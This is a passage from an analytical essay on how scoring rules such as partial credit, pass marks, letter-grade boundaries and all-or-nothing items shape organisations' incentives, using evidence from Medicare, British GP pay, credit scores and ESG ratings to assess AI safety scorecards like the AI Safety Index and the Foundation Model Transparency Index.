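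The example company shows how partial credit can discourage real work. It commissioned an external audit that took 5 units of effort and earned 10 points, when each point was worth 0.6 units of effort to it. Suppose the assessors now give 5 points for a written commitment to hold an audit, which takes 0.5 units, and 5 more for the audit itself, which takes 4.5. The commitment is worth 3 units to the company, six times the effort it requires. The audit is also worth 3, which is less than the effort it requires, so the company makes the commitment but doesn't hold the audit.

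Including its two documents and its uplift trial, the company now has 35 of the 40 points. If the unfulfilled commitment does nothing for safety, the total safety value has fallen from 15.5 to 7.5. In general, a company stops after the first of two steps when

$$\frac{c_1}{p_1} < v < \frac{c_2}{p_2}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two steps and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the points they earn. In this case, the company stops halfway whenever a point is worth between 0.1 and 0.9. Before the split, it would have commissioned the audit at any value above 0.5, so the new rule loses the audit when a point is worth between 0.5 and 0.9.

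The assessors could fix this by giving 1 point for the commitment and 9 for the audit, in proportion to their costs. The company would then do both at any value above 0.5, just as it would if the audit were a single item worth 10 points. The problem is therefore that the early step earned too many points. Assessors rarely know a company's costs, though, and steps that look equal on paper can easily differ in practice.

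Partial credit also has benefits. When a point is worth 0.3, the company would not commission the audit under either rule, but partial credit gets it to write a commitment that employees or regulators might later hold it to.

### Points for saying what a company will do

AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, scored companies partly on whether they had already put particular safeguards in place, such as checks on their customers' identities. One critic argued that these safeguards were not worth their cost for the models of the time, which posed little risk, and that a company should therefore get credit for a credible plan to introduce them when its models became dangerous.

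Stein-Perlman agreed in principle but doubted the change would alter any company's score. He suggested that a company could earn the points either by checking identities or by showing that it was ready to start and had not set the threshold for doing so too high.

Another participant was uneasy about awarding points for statements of intent, and opposed it entirely for the protection of model weights. They thought a company should have to demonstrate security that already worked, because no evidence that it could build such security later would be fully convincing. A different critic thought the scorecard already gave too many points for voluntary commitments that companies could easily break.

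Much of this disagreement depends on how long a safeguard takes to build. A company could start checking identities fairly quickly, so a good plan may be nearly as useful as the checks while its models pose little risk. Strong security takes years to develop, and a company that waits until it has a dangerous model will be too late. A plan is also a poor substitute for the example company's audit, because outsiders can't tell from a promise to hold one next year whether the company follows its framework now.

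### Small payments to American hospitals

Medicare's Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme has applied a mostly proportional rule to about 3,000 hospitals since the 2013 fiscal year. Medicare holds back a share of each hospital's payments, initially 1% and eventually 2%, and redistributes the money according to a total score (Norton, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Moneyball in Medicare*).

Medicare scores hospitals on measures such as survival after a heart attack. On each measure, a hospital earns no achievement points if it is below the median and 10 if it matches the average of the best tenth of hospitals. Between those limits, better results earn more points. A hospital can also earn up to 9 points for improving on its own earlier result, and Medicare counts the higher of the two scores. A straight-line formula then turns the total score into a bonus or penalty.

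The evaluations have been disappointing. Ryan, Burgess and colleagues (2015), in *The early effects of Medicare's mandatory hospital pay-for-performance program*, found no improvement in quality linked to the start of the payments. They saw some evidence that hospitals had improved their clinical procedures before the payments began, but could not tell whether the hospitals had done so in anticipation of them.

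In 2017, Ryan and colleagues reported on the programme's first four years. They compared participating hospitals with small rural hospitals outside the programme that had similar earlier results. Neither clinical procedures nor patients' experiences improved significantly more in the participating hospitals. The 30-day death rate among pneumonia patients fell by 0.43 percentage points more there, but the differences for heart attack and heart failure patients were not statistically significant.

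Small rural hospitals may differ from the rest in ways that matching cannot remove. Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues therefore compared participating hospitals with one another in *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* (2019). They reasoned that the payments would matter more to hospitals that depended heavily on Medicare. Medicare patients accounted for 61% of inpatient days at the 540 most dependent hospitals and 41% at the other 1,362. Between 2009 and 2016, the two groups' changes in death rates differed by less than 0.12 percentage points for all three conditions, and the benefit for pneumonia patients did not reappear. But because both groups faced the payments, this comparison would not show any improvement they shared.

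Small stakes are a plausible explanation. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, most bonuses and penalties were less than half of one percent. Hospital officials told GAO that the programme reinforced improvements already under way but did not lead to major changes. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes Ryan and his colleagues suggesting that simpler criteria and larger incentives might have worked better.

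Other evidence suggests that hospitals respond when they have something to gain. *Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Lawton and Li, 2020), a follow-up to the earlier paper, covers about 2,700 hospitals from 2015 to 2018. It calculates how much each hospital would have earned by moving up a tenth of the distribution on a given measure. For heart-attack survival, the average gain was about $22,000 for hospitals that served many poor or uninsured patients and $15,000 for the others. More than 30% of hospitals would have earned nothing, because the improvement would not have changed their points.

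Hospitals with a positive incentive improved more than those with none, and larger incentives brought larger improvements. Improvement jumped as soon as the incentive rose above zero, which supports giving every organisation some reward for its next step. Part of the pattern may be chance, because a hospital's position determines both its incentive and how far its results are likely to rebound after a bad year. The researchers adjusted for each hospital's starting performance, but that may not fully remove the problem.

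These results are compatible with the disappointing evaluations. Hospitals may have shifted effort towards the measures that paid them most without doing more overall, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on multiple tasks.

### Larger payments to British doctors

Britain's National Health Service attached far more money to a similar rule. From 2004, its Quality and Outcomes Framework paid family doctors' practices according to 146 indicators. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008) report in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* that the scheme raised doctors' incomes by about a quarter. An average practice with four doctors could earn around £130,000 from the scheme in 2005/06.

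Many of the clinical indicators measured the share of eligible patients who received a treatment or reached a health goal. Payment rose in a straight line from 25% of patients to an upper limit, then stopped. For controlling blood pressure in patients with coronary heart disease, for example, the limit was 70% and the maximum was 19 points. The scheme calculated the share as:

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{P - E}$$

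$N$ is the number of patients who met the goal, $P$ is the number with the disease, and $E$ is the number the practice excluded as unsuitable. Doctors could exclude patients for good reasons, such as terminal illness or failing to attend after three invitations.

Practices could also exclude patients whom they should have treated. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with heart disease and has controlled the blood pressure of 60. It earns 14.8 points. If it excludes ten of the other 40, its share rises from 60% to 67% and it earns 17.6 points. To gain as much through treatment, it would have to control the blood pressure of about seven more patients.

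Gravelle and his colleagues used the upper limit to look for this kind of gaming in 916 Scottish practices. Only practices below the limit gained by excluding more patients, and the payment per point rose by 75% in the second year. Practices that had been below the limit in the first year excluded 8.55% of patients in the second, compared with an estimated 7.25% without the incentive. The paper also gives a lower estimate of the extra exclusions, at 0.87% of patients, or about one in nine of those excluded.

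Practices below the limit may also have had patients who were harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for local deprivation, illness and ethnicity, and in a 2010 journal article they also found suspicious differences in exclusions within the same practice. The gaming took place on the part of the scale where credit rose with performance, so proportional credit did not prevent it. Controls were also weak. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* notes that doctors could exclude any number of patients and that outside inspections were not comprehensive.

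*Do the UK government's new Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) scores adequately measure primary care performance?* also cites Doran and colleagues' study of exclusions and warns that inappropriate exclusions could weaken the link between a practice's score and its patients' health. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, reports that doctors were slightly more likely to exclude patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses. Excluded patients were also more likely to die in the following year, but this alone does not prove gaming, because the rules allowed doctors to exclude the terminally ill.

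About 91% of practices reported results above the upper limits for payment, and they could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income. Gravelle and his colleagues take this as a sign that doctors also cared about their patients. The scheme's effect on care is less certain, because quality had been rising since the late 1990s and early studies suggested only that the scheme might have sped up some of the activities it rewarded.

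AI scorecards could run into the same problem with ratios. If an item rewarded companies for the share of their frontier models that outsiders had tested, a company could raise its score by calling fewer of its models "frontier". Counting the tests would avoid that, but would favour companies that release many models.

### Showing borrowers their scores

Credit scores change in small steps as people pay their bills, run up debts or apply for loans. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) tested whether borrowers act differently when they see their FICO score, which American lenders widely use. Because the same formula applied to everyone, the experiment can show whether people respond to a finely graded score, but not whether they would respond better to a score that rises in proportion to performance than to one that doesn't.

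The experiment covered 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a student-loan company that had begun showing borrowers their scores online. The researchers randomly assigned about 90% of them to receive quarterly emails saying an updated score was available. The rest could see their scores but received no emails. The web page gave two reasons for each person's score, such as a late payment or a short credit history.

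In the first year, 32% of the people who received emails looked at their scores, 8 percentage points more than in the control group. The share with a payment at least 30 days late fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 4%, and the average score rose by 0.7 points. The researchers estimate that looking at the page raised scores by 8.2 points for people who looked because of the emails. This assumes the emails affected scores only by getting people to look. If an email from a lender also reminded people to pay, the effect of seeing the score was smaller than estimated.

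In a survey of a small subset of the borrowers, people who received the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at identifying which actions would raise them. Learning that they had been too optimistic may therefore have done more to change some borrowers' behaviour than learning the scoring rule. The benefits lasted after the emails stopped. A separate group received them for only three quarters, and a year later its financial results did not differ significantly from those of people who were still receiving them.

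In another American experiment, *Nudging credit scores in the field*, text reminders about credit improved the payment patterns of people with middling credit scores but did not raise their scores. The reminders lowered the scores of people who started with high ones, because more of their debts went to collection.

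## Grade boundaries and pass marks

A FICO score can move one point at a time, but a lender may turn away everyone below 620. With that lender, one more point would get a borrower at 619 past the cut-off, while someone already at 640 would gain nothing from another ten. A boundary like this is a cliff, where a small change in score brings a large change in grade, label or payment. Publishers create cliffs when they use letter grades, pass marks or stars, and people who use a score can create them by choosing their own cut-offs.

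### What a pass mark buys

The example company can earn 10 points for each of two documents, an uplift trial and an audit. Suppose individual points no longer have any value to the company, but passing brings a prize worth 8 units of effort, such as a government contract. The company will reach the pass mark by whichever route takes the least effort, provided that route takes less than 8 units.

| Rule | Cheapest way to collect | Cost | What the company does | Safety value |
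|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 20 | Two documents | 2 | Writes both documents | 1.5 |
| Pass mark of 30 | Documents and trial | 6 | Writes the documents and runs the trial | 7.5 |
| Pass mark of 40 | All four items | 11 | Nothing | 0 |
| No pass mark, 0.2 units per point | Any item, for 2 units each | 1 to 5 | Writes both documents | 1.5 |

A pass mark of 30 produces five times as much safety as spreading the same prize evenly over the 40 points. Under the even spread, the trial earns the company 2 units and costs 4, so the company skips it. Under the pass mark, the company earns nothing for its documents unless it also runs the trial. This is the main argument for a pass mark, but it depends on setting the mark at the right level. Reaching a pass mark of 40 would cost the company more than the prize is worth, so it doesn't even write the documents. A publisher who doesn't know the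 company's costs can't tell at what pass mark the company would give up.

The company also looks for the 30 points that take the least effort rather than the most useful ones. Choosing the audit instead of the trial would take one more unit of effort and add 2 more to safety, but the company has no reason to do so.

A pass mark affects companies differently depending on where they start. A company that has already written the documents and run the trial needs only the audit to reach 40. The audit costs 5, so the company goes ahead, although the same pass mark discouraged the company that had nothing. If companies must renew every item for each edition, one that has completed all four can drop its audit under a pass mark of 30 and still collect the prize. Companies just below the pass mark therefore put in more effort, while those far below or safely above it put in less.

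The point that gets a company to the line becomes very valuable. A company with 29 points would put up to 8 units of effort into getting the thirtieth, which is 40 times what a point is worth under the even spread. It would do so whether the improvement was real or fake.

### Letter grades in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index has thirteen grades, separated by twelve boundaries. Most adjacent grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so crossing one boundary has a small effect compared with crossing a single pass mark. But an F is worth 0 and a D− is worth 0.7, so an expert who raises a company's domain grade from F to D− gives it about twice as much credit as any other step would.

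The Future of Life Institute lists these values in its full report but gives no rounding rule, and its web page lists values only for whole letters. The Index appears to have rounded down since at least mid-2025, because the letters given for all 24 overall scores in the tables for the Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions fit that rule. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given a higher letter in 13 of the 24 cases, including a B− for each of Anthropic's scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66.

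Because the rule rounds down, a company's letter grade and score can give different impressions of it. The table shows the eight companies that appeared in both of the latest editions.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
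| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, and its grade dropped. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud's by nearly four times as much, but both kept their grades. The arrows in the institute's results table show changes in letter grade rather than score, so OpenAI has a downward arrow and Google DeepMind has none.

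A change of 0.03 is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct. If all seven experts had graded every domain, the overall score would be an average of 42 grades, and lowering one grade by a single step of 0.3 would reduce the score by about 0.007. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, or roughly three such steps. Between the two editions, two experts left the panel and a new one joined, and the institute added items on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's grades also fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing and rose in current harms and existential safety, and these larger changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

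The boundaries also leave some companies much closer to a higher grade than others. If every expert raised Anthropic's grade by one step in a single domain, its overall score would rise by at least 0.05, enough for a B−. The same improvement would return OpenAI to a C+. Mistral, with 0.33, needs another 0.37 points to rise above an F, about nine times as much as Anthropic needs for its next grade. If companies care about the letter, the Index therefore gives the leaders a stronger reason to make small improvements than it gives Mistral, which is in last place.

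Whether companies care about the letter depends partly on what other people see, and the press has mostly reported letters. Fortune (2025) wrote that few grades in the Winter edition rose above a C, and the Los Angeles Times reported a "C-plus" for both OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic was 0.36 points ahead. In the summer, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's score had hardly moved and was still between the other two, but a reader of the Los Angeles Times and Axios accounts would think it had dropped from Anthropic's level to Google DeepMind's. eWeek did print the scores of all three.

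The lower grade may still have done OpenAI little harm. Axios highlighted changes in rank, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh, but did not mention that OpenAI's grade had been higher six months earlier. Rank may matter more than letter grade for companies with close rivals, and no rounding rule can remove the boundaries between ranks.

### Medicare's penalties and bonuses

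Since October 2014, Medicare has cut payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on conditions that patients acquire during their stay, such as infections and bedsores. The full cut applies to a hospital just inside the worst quarter but not to one just outside it.

Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, tested whether a penalty led hospitals to improve. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares organisations just on either side of a cut-off. These organisations should be alike in most respects, so the cut-off probably caused any sudden difference in what they do next. The study covered 3,238 hospitals, and Medicare penalised 724 of them in the first year.

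Penalised hospitals had 0.16 fewer of these conditions per 1,000 stays than expected without the penalty, but the estimate was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more, against a starting average of 2.72, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a small rise. Readmissions and deaths did not change significantly either. Large teaching hospitals and those with many poor patients were more likely to be penalised, so the programme took money from hospitals with harder cases without clear evidence that it made them safer.

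The comparison measures the effect of receiving a penalty, not of being threatened with one. Hospitals on both sides of the line knew they could lose money the following year, so those that narrowly passed had as much reason to improve as those that narrowly failed. If both groups worked harder, the study would find no difference between them. The result is still evidence against the idea that failing itself prompts hospitals to improve.

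Medicare Advantage rewards insurers for reaching a threshold instead of penalising them for missing it. In this programme, private insurers provide Medicare coverage, and Medicare rates their contracts from one to five stars in half-star steps. Contracts with at least four stars qualify for a bonus, which generally raises their payment benchmark by 5 percentage points, or by 10 in some counties. Because Medicare rounds to the nearest half star, an established contract qualifies with a score of 3.75 but not 3.74.

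Some insurers crossed the four-star line without improving care. They merged a contract with fewer than four stars into one with four or more, and the surviving contract's rating then applied to all members. In 2018 Congress changed the law so that a merged contract receives an average of the old ratings, weighted by membership. A scorecard that graded AI models separately could invite a similar move if a company could call a poorly tested model a version of a well-tested one.

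Closing that loophole did not remove the cliff. In 2020 MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended replacing the bonus programme with one that had no "cliff" effects, so that insurers would gain from improvements anywhere on the scale.

### Lines that move with everyone else's scores

Medicare always penalises the worst-performing quarter of hospitals, however much they all improve. A hospital can reduce its infections and still move into the penalised group because others reduced theirs more.

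A hospital's star rating also depends on other hospitals' results, because Medicare sets the boundaries between ratings with a clustering method. The method divides the summary scores into five groups so that the scores within each group are as close together as possible. Medicare also caps the ratings of some hospitals with poor safety results.

Suppose the method sorts five hospitals, scoring 40, 42, 50, 54 and 56, into two groups. It puts the first two in the lower group and the other three in the upper one. A year later, the middle hospital has improved from 50 to 51, but the two above it have risen to 62 and 64. The method now puts the middle hospital in the lower group with those at 40 and 42, so it loses a star even though its score rose.

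For an organisation deciding how much to do, a moving line turns a known target into a gamble. It takes a step when

$$P \times \Delta q > c$$

where $P$ is the value of the prize, $\Delta q$ is how much the step raises the chance of passing and $c$ is its cost. Suppose the example company thinks the pass mark is equally likely to be 20, 30 or 40 points, and the prize is again worth 8. Writing the two documents raises its chance of passing from zero to a third, which is worth about 2.7 and costs 2, so it writes them. Running the trial adds another third, which is also worth 2.7 but costs 4, so it stops there.

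The uncertainty therefore has the same result as spreading the prize evenly. The publisher loses the trial that a known mark of 30 would have produced, but avoids the complete inaction that a known mark of 40 would have caused. Random scoring errors have a similar effect, because a company that can't predict its score to the nearest point can't aim exactly at the mark.

Relative grade boundaries have the advantage of cancelling out changes that affect every company. Of the eight companies graded in both recent editions of the AI Safety Index, seven scored lower in the later one. Their safety practices may have deteriorated, or the new items and altered panel may have made the grading harsher. If the institute graded companies only against one another, harsher grading would not affect their grades. But neither would a real decline across the whole industry, which is one of the most important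 things a safety scorecard could detect.

Relative grade boundaries are even less attractive when there are so few AI companies. With eight or nine companies, one new entrant or one big improvement could move every boundary. A rule that failed the lowest-scoring quarter of companies would have failed DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in Winter 2025, when the institute's absolute standards failed nobody. A company that shared a useful safety method with its competitors would also raise its own pass mark. The Index's absolute standards avoid this problem, although companies still compete for places in the ranking.

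### Investors on either side of an ESG label

MSCI gives companies an ESG score from 0 to 10 and divides the scale into seven equal bands, from CCC to AAA. It labels the bands below 2.857 "Laggard", those from 7.143 up "Leader" and those in between "Average". Companies that score 7.1 and 7.2 have almost the same record, but only the second is a Leader.

Davani (2024), in *The Power of ESG Labels*, used these two cut-offs and scores from 2011 to 2019 to study how investors treat US companies. ESG investors, such as institutions that had signed a set of principles for responsible investment, owned more of the companies just above the Leader line than of those just below it. Contrary to what a rater might expect, they also owned more of the companies just inside the Laggard group than of similar companies just above it.

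Davani attributes this to investors who buy shares in poorly rated companies to press for improvements, and who profit if the label later rises. A separate analysis in the same paper followed companies over time. When a company moved down from Average to Laggard, ESG investors' ownership began to fall, and when a Laggard became Average, it began to rise. Davani puts more trust in the comparison at the cut-off, because it compares similar companies in the same year. Investors notice the label in both analyses, but because the results differ, it is uncertain whether a company on the lower boundary would want to cross it.

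The letter grade changes at the same scores as the label, from B to BB at the lower cut-off and from A to AA at the upper one, so the design can't show whether investors responded to "Leader" or to "AA". *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* supports the broader point that investors respond to the rating itself. When a company's rating rose for mechanical reasons, with no matching change in its conduct, ESG funds became more likely to add it to their portfolios. Funds that already held its shares did not buy more.

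The companies themselves may also respond to the label. Davani's earlier paper, *The Effects of ESG Ratings on Firms' Financial Decisions*, covered 3,186 US companies and looked only at the upper cut-off. Scores tended to fall over the following year on both sides of the cut-off, but fell less among the new Leaders. Davani concludes that these companies worked to keep a label that made it cheaper to raise money from shareholders. The new Leaders believed their cost of capital was lower and relied more on issuing shares and less on borrowing, but they did not appear to have better investment opportunities.

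This conclusion holds only if companies land on one side of the line or the other more or less at random. Davani argues that they do, because MSCI uses only public information and companies can't appeal their ratings. But the assumption can also fail if the rater adjusts scores near the line.

### Raters who hold scores in place

A 2026 working paper, described in MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026), presents evidence that MSCI did that. Florian Berg, who also worked on the study of MSCI upgrades and downgrades, wrote it with Jess Cornaggia, Cristian Foroni and Francesco Tripoli. They call the pattern a "traffic light effect" because scores pile up just before the line that would change a company's letter rating, like cars at a red light.

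MSCI calculates scores by a published method, but committees review the result if a company is about to enter the top or bottom grade, if its rating would move by two or more grades, if an analyst thinks the model's assessment is wrong, or if the data are doubtful. The researchers took monthly ratings from 2014 to 2022 and worked out what each score would have been under the published rules. The published scores bunched just below the boundaries for higher grades and just above those for lower ones, but the reconstructed scores did not, so the researchers concluded that the committees had introduced the bunching.

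The researchers suggest that MSCI made the adjustments to spare its customers the cost of trading shares whenever a rating changed. The adjustments also tended to be larger when a new rating would have moved away from a rival rater's. To test whether the two raters had just reacted to the same facts, the researchers used the rival's decision in 2020 to change its method and rewrite its old scores. MSCI's adjustments matched the rival's original scores better than the rewritten ones. This suggests MSCI was influenced by the rival's scores, but both raters could still have shared an opinion about a company that the rival's new method no longer reflected.

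MSCI (2026) rejects the study. It says that the researchers could not fully reproduce its scores because some settings changed during the year, and that they did not account for a 2020 update to its method. It also denies that its analysts can see competitors' ESG scores. Its chart of about 9,000 current scores shows no systematic bunching at the letter boundaries.

The chart is from April 2026, so it can't show what happened between 2014 and 2022. MSCI also writes that "where historical patterns occurred" it found and addressed them by updating its method, which is compatible with some bunching in the past. The objection about reconstruction is more serious. If the researchers used the wrong settings, they may have mistaken their own errors for committee decisions, although random errors would tend to spread the scores out rather than cluster them next to a boundary. MSCI lets its clients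 see scores from before the committees adjusted them, so a direct comparison could settle much of the dispute.

The researchers found that only 24.3% of 129,702 yearly company records that went through a committee ended with a new letter rating. MSCI responds that at least 25% of all its ratings change each year. Neither percentage shows whether the committees suppressed changes, because that depends on how many ratings would have changed without them.

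The cost to investors is also disputed. According to MIT Sloan, companies lost about 2.8% of their share value in the year after a downgrade, while the researchers found no such fall when a committee had apparently blocked the downgrade. For a $10 billion company, they put the avoided loss at $300 million to $400 million in the following months. They see a blocked downgrade as bad news that investors never received. But *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* found that fund managers use the ratings mainly to comply with ESG mandates, not as news about a company's underlying business. If so, part of the fall may come from funds reacting to the letter grade itself, and blocking a downgrade would prevent that part of the fall without hiding much information.

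It is also unclear how quickly share prices respond. The asset manager Mirova describes a replication of a 2022 study that had found abnormal returns of −1.2% a month after MSCI downgrades and +0.6% after upgrades. After the replication corrected errors in the method, neither figure differed significantly from zero. This casts less doubt on the slow decline over a year that Berg and his colleagues report.

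The publisher of an AI scorecard faces the same choice between accuracy and stability. Companies will gain and lose grades by chance if letters change whenever a score crosses a boundary, but readers will miss real changes if the publisher keeps letters the same without saying so. A published buffer would be more transparent. The AI Safety Index, for example, could change a letter only when the score had moved at least 0.05 beyond the boundary. OpenAI scored 2.10, 2.31 and 2.28 in the last three editions, so it would have had a C throughout, instead of rising to a C+ and falling back. The buffer would, however, briefly delay recognition of a small but real improvement.

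The Index leaves less room for the kind of adjustment the MSCI study describes, because its overall score averages grades from several experts. Anthropic scored just below a B− in three editions, but three scores from one company are too few to show bunching.

### Lending around a credit score of 620

The users of a score can create a pass mark that isn't in its formula. The formula for FICO credit scores has no boundary at 620, but the American mortgage industry came to treat that score as a minimum for many loans.

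Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied loans to borrowers with credit scores near 620 before the financial crisis. Lenders often sold their loans to investors, who pooled them into securities, and loans were easier to sell if the borrower scored at least 620. Among loans that required little proof of income, about twice as many were just above this cutoff as just below it. Borrowers at 621 should be slightly safer than borrowers at 619, but the loans just above the cutoff defaulted about 10% to 25% more often.

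Keys and colleagues attribute this to lenders' incentives. A lender that expects to keep a loan has a reason to check things the score doesn't cover, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. A lender that expects to sell the loan will bear less of any loss, so it checks less. They think lenders were careless about loans above 620 because those loans were easy to sell.

*Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) offers a different explanation for the same pattern. In the 1990s, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders to examine applicants with scores below 620 more closely. Careful checks cost roughly the same for every applicant but prevent more losses among risky ones, so a lender has a reason to reserve them for applicants with low scores even if it keeps all its loans. Below 620, these checks turn away the worst applicants, which leaves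 fewer loans and fewer defaults. The jump in defaults above 620 would show that lenders had followed the advice, rather than that selling loans had made them careless.

The two explanations make different predictions for groups of loans in which the share that lenders sell does not change at 620. If selling causes the carelessness, defaults should not jump at 620 in those groups. Bubb and Kaufman found some in which defaults still jumped. Keys and colleagues replied in 2012 that the market for ordinary mortgages and the riskier subprime market worked differently, and that researchers should examine them separately. They still found an effect of selling on subprime loans with little proof of income.

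The two sides disagree about why lenders chose the cutoff, but they agree that lenders checked borrowers above it less carefully. A customer or government agency that required an AI company to have at least a C might do the same, examining companies with a C− closely and accepting those with a C because of their grade. Google DeepMind, at 2.01, would then avoid closer examination by a hundredth of a point.

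## All-or-nothing items, minimums and caps

A company can reach a pass mark without doing the most useful work on the list. When the example company needed 30 points, it ran the trial and skipped the audit because the trial took less effort. A publisher who thinks the audit is essential can write a rule that prevents other work from making up for skipping it. Such a rule can apply to a single item, which then earns full points or none, or to a bundle of items that count only if the company meets them all. It can also apply to the whole score, so that the weakest item or domain sets or caps the grade.

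### Complete work or none

Suppose the audit is a single all-or-nothing item worth 10 points and takes 5 units of effort. If the company values each point at 0.6 units of effort, the item is worth 6 units to it and it commissions the audit. If it values each point at 0.45, the item is worth only 4.5 units and it does nothing towards the audit. If a written commitment earned half the points, the company would make the commitment in both cases but would not commission the audit in either.

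Only the remaining work matters to this decision. If the company had already done 3 of the 5 units because a customer asked for them, it would finish the audit at any value above 0.2.

With a bundle, the company might earn 40 points for completing all four items and nothing otherwise, which gives it the same choice as a pass mark of 40. A minimum rule instead ties the grade to the lowest item. If the grade is four times the lowest item, then

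$$S = 4 \times \min(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$$

where $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the scores on the four items and the highest possible grade is still 40. To raise its grade by 4 points, the company has to add a point to every item, which costs 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1 units of effort. It will do so if a point is worth more than 0.275.

At 0.3, the company completes everything, because the full grade is worth 12 and costs 11. The safety value is 15.5, compared with 1.5 when the publisher added up the items and the company stopped after the two documents. At 0.25, the full grade is worth only 10, less than it costs, so the company doesn't write even the documents. The rule works at 0.3 because the documents earn much more than they cost, and the company can't get that surplus without also completing the trial and the audit.

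A cap is milder because it makes only one item or domain compulsory. Suppose the publisher adds up the points as before, but no company can score more than 10 without a complete audit. The table compares the three rules, with the resulting safety value in brackets.

| Value of a point | Points added up | Capped at 10 without an audit | Four times the lowest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both documents (1.5) | One document (0.5 or 1) | Nothing (0) |
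| 0.35 | Both documents (1.5) | Both documents and the audit (9.5) | All four items (15.5) |
| 0.45 | Documents and trial (7.5) | All four items (15.5) | All four items (15.5) |

The minimum rule gives the best result at 0.35 and the worst at 0.25. The cap is less extreme at both values, but it works only if the publisher makes the right item compulsory. If the publisher had chosen the whistleblowing policy, the cap would have changed nothing, because the company would have written that policy anyway.

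### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index awards a point

The FMTI consists of 100 all-or-nothing items, so its results depend on the threshold for each item. Every item has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues had two team members separately score all 1,300 combinations of company and item. The two agreed on 89.4%, up from about 85% in each of the two earlier editions, and the rest were settled by discussion.

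Many of those decisions were easy because the company had disclosed nothing. Initial scores averaged about 31, and two people who each awarded 31% of the points at random would agree 57% of the time. The scorers agreed far more often than that, but still disagreed on between ten and eleven items per company. By comparison, DeepSeek and Alibaba finished six points apart.

The researchers then sent each company its scores and the reasons for them. Companies had a week to give a first response, and many then exchanged emails or met with the researchers. On average they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 items and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. A few of the changes came from the researchers' efforts to apply the standards evenly.

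This exchange makes an all-or-nothing item less harsh, because a company that narrowly missed a point learns exactly what is missing. It also gives an advantage to companies whose staff have time to argue.

Some all-or-nothing items award the point for incomplete work. A company earns the point for evaluating its model's risks if it gives clear results for most of the risks it has listed, whereas the item on data processing requires every method. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". Wan and colleagues now require a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development.

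### Useful disclosures that earned nothing

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes each company's answers alongside the score and the reason for it. The cases below all scored zero and come from CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

| Company and item | What the company disclosed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outside testing before release | The testers' names, including METR and Apollo Research | The terms of the testing and any payments |
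| OpenAI: free credits for researchers | Two programmes, offering up to $1,000 per researcher and $25,000 per project | Selection criteria and a timetable for decisions |
| Anthropic: treatment of data workers | Detailed standards for workers' wellbeing | Pay |
| Anthropic: data processing methods | Methods "including deduplication and classification" | A list that was clearly complete |
| Anthropic: basic model properties | The kinds of input and output the model handles | Its size, components and architecture |

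The missing information often matters. If readers know who tested a model but not on what terms, they can't tell whether the company could have suppressed a bad result. Anthropic also named its outside testers and lost the same point for the same reason. Each company's disclosures did earn it a point on a neighbouring item about the parties it had engaged to evaluate risks.

However, under the notes for the outside-testing item, a company can also earn the point by disclosing that no outsider tested its model. That makes sense in an index of transparency, because the reader learns whether outsiders tested the model. In a safety scorecard it would be perverse, because a company that commissioned tests but kept the contracts private would score below one that commissioned none and said so. Several other items work the same way. A company can earn the point on risk thresholds by disclosing that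 it doesn't use any, and the point on preventing theft of its model by disclosing that it has taken no measures.

Meeting an all-or-nothing item in full could sometimes do harm. One item requires companies to release the code and prompts for all their risk evaluations so that outsiders can repeat them. Anthropic replied that some of its tests were public, but that it kept others private because they contained dangerous information or because it did not want them to end up in training data. It scored zero on this item. By giving partial credit, a publisher could reward a company for releasing what is safe without giving it a reason to publish the rest.

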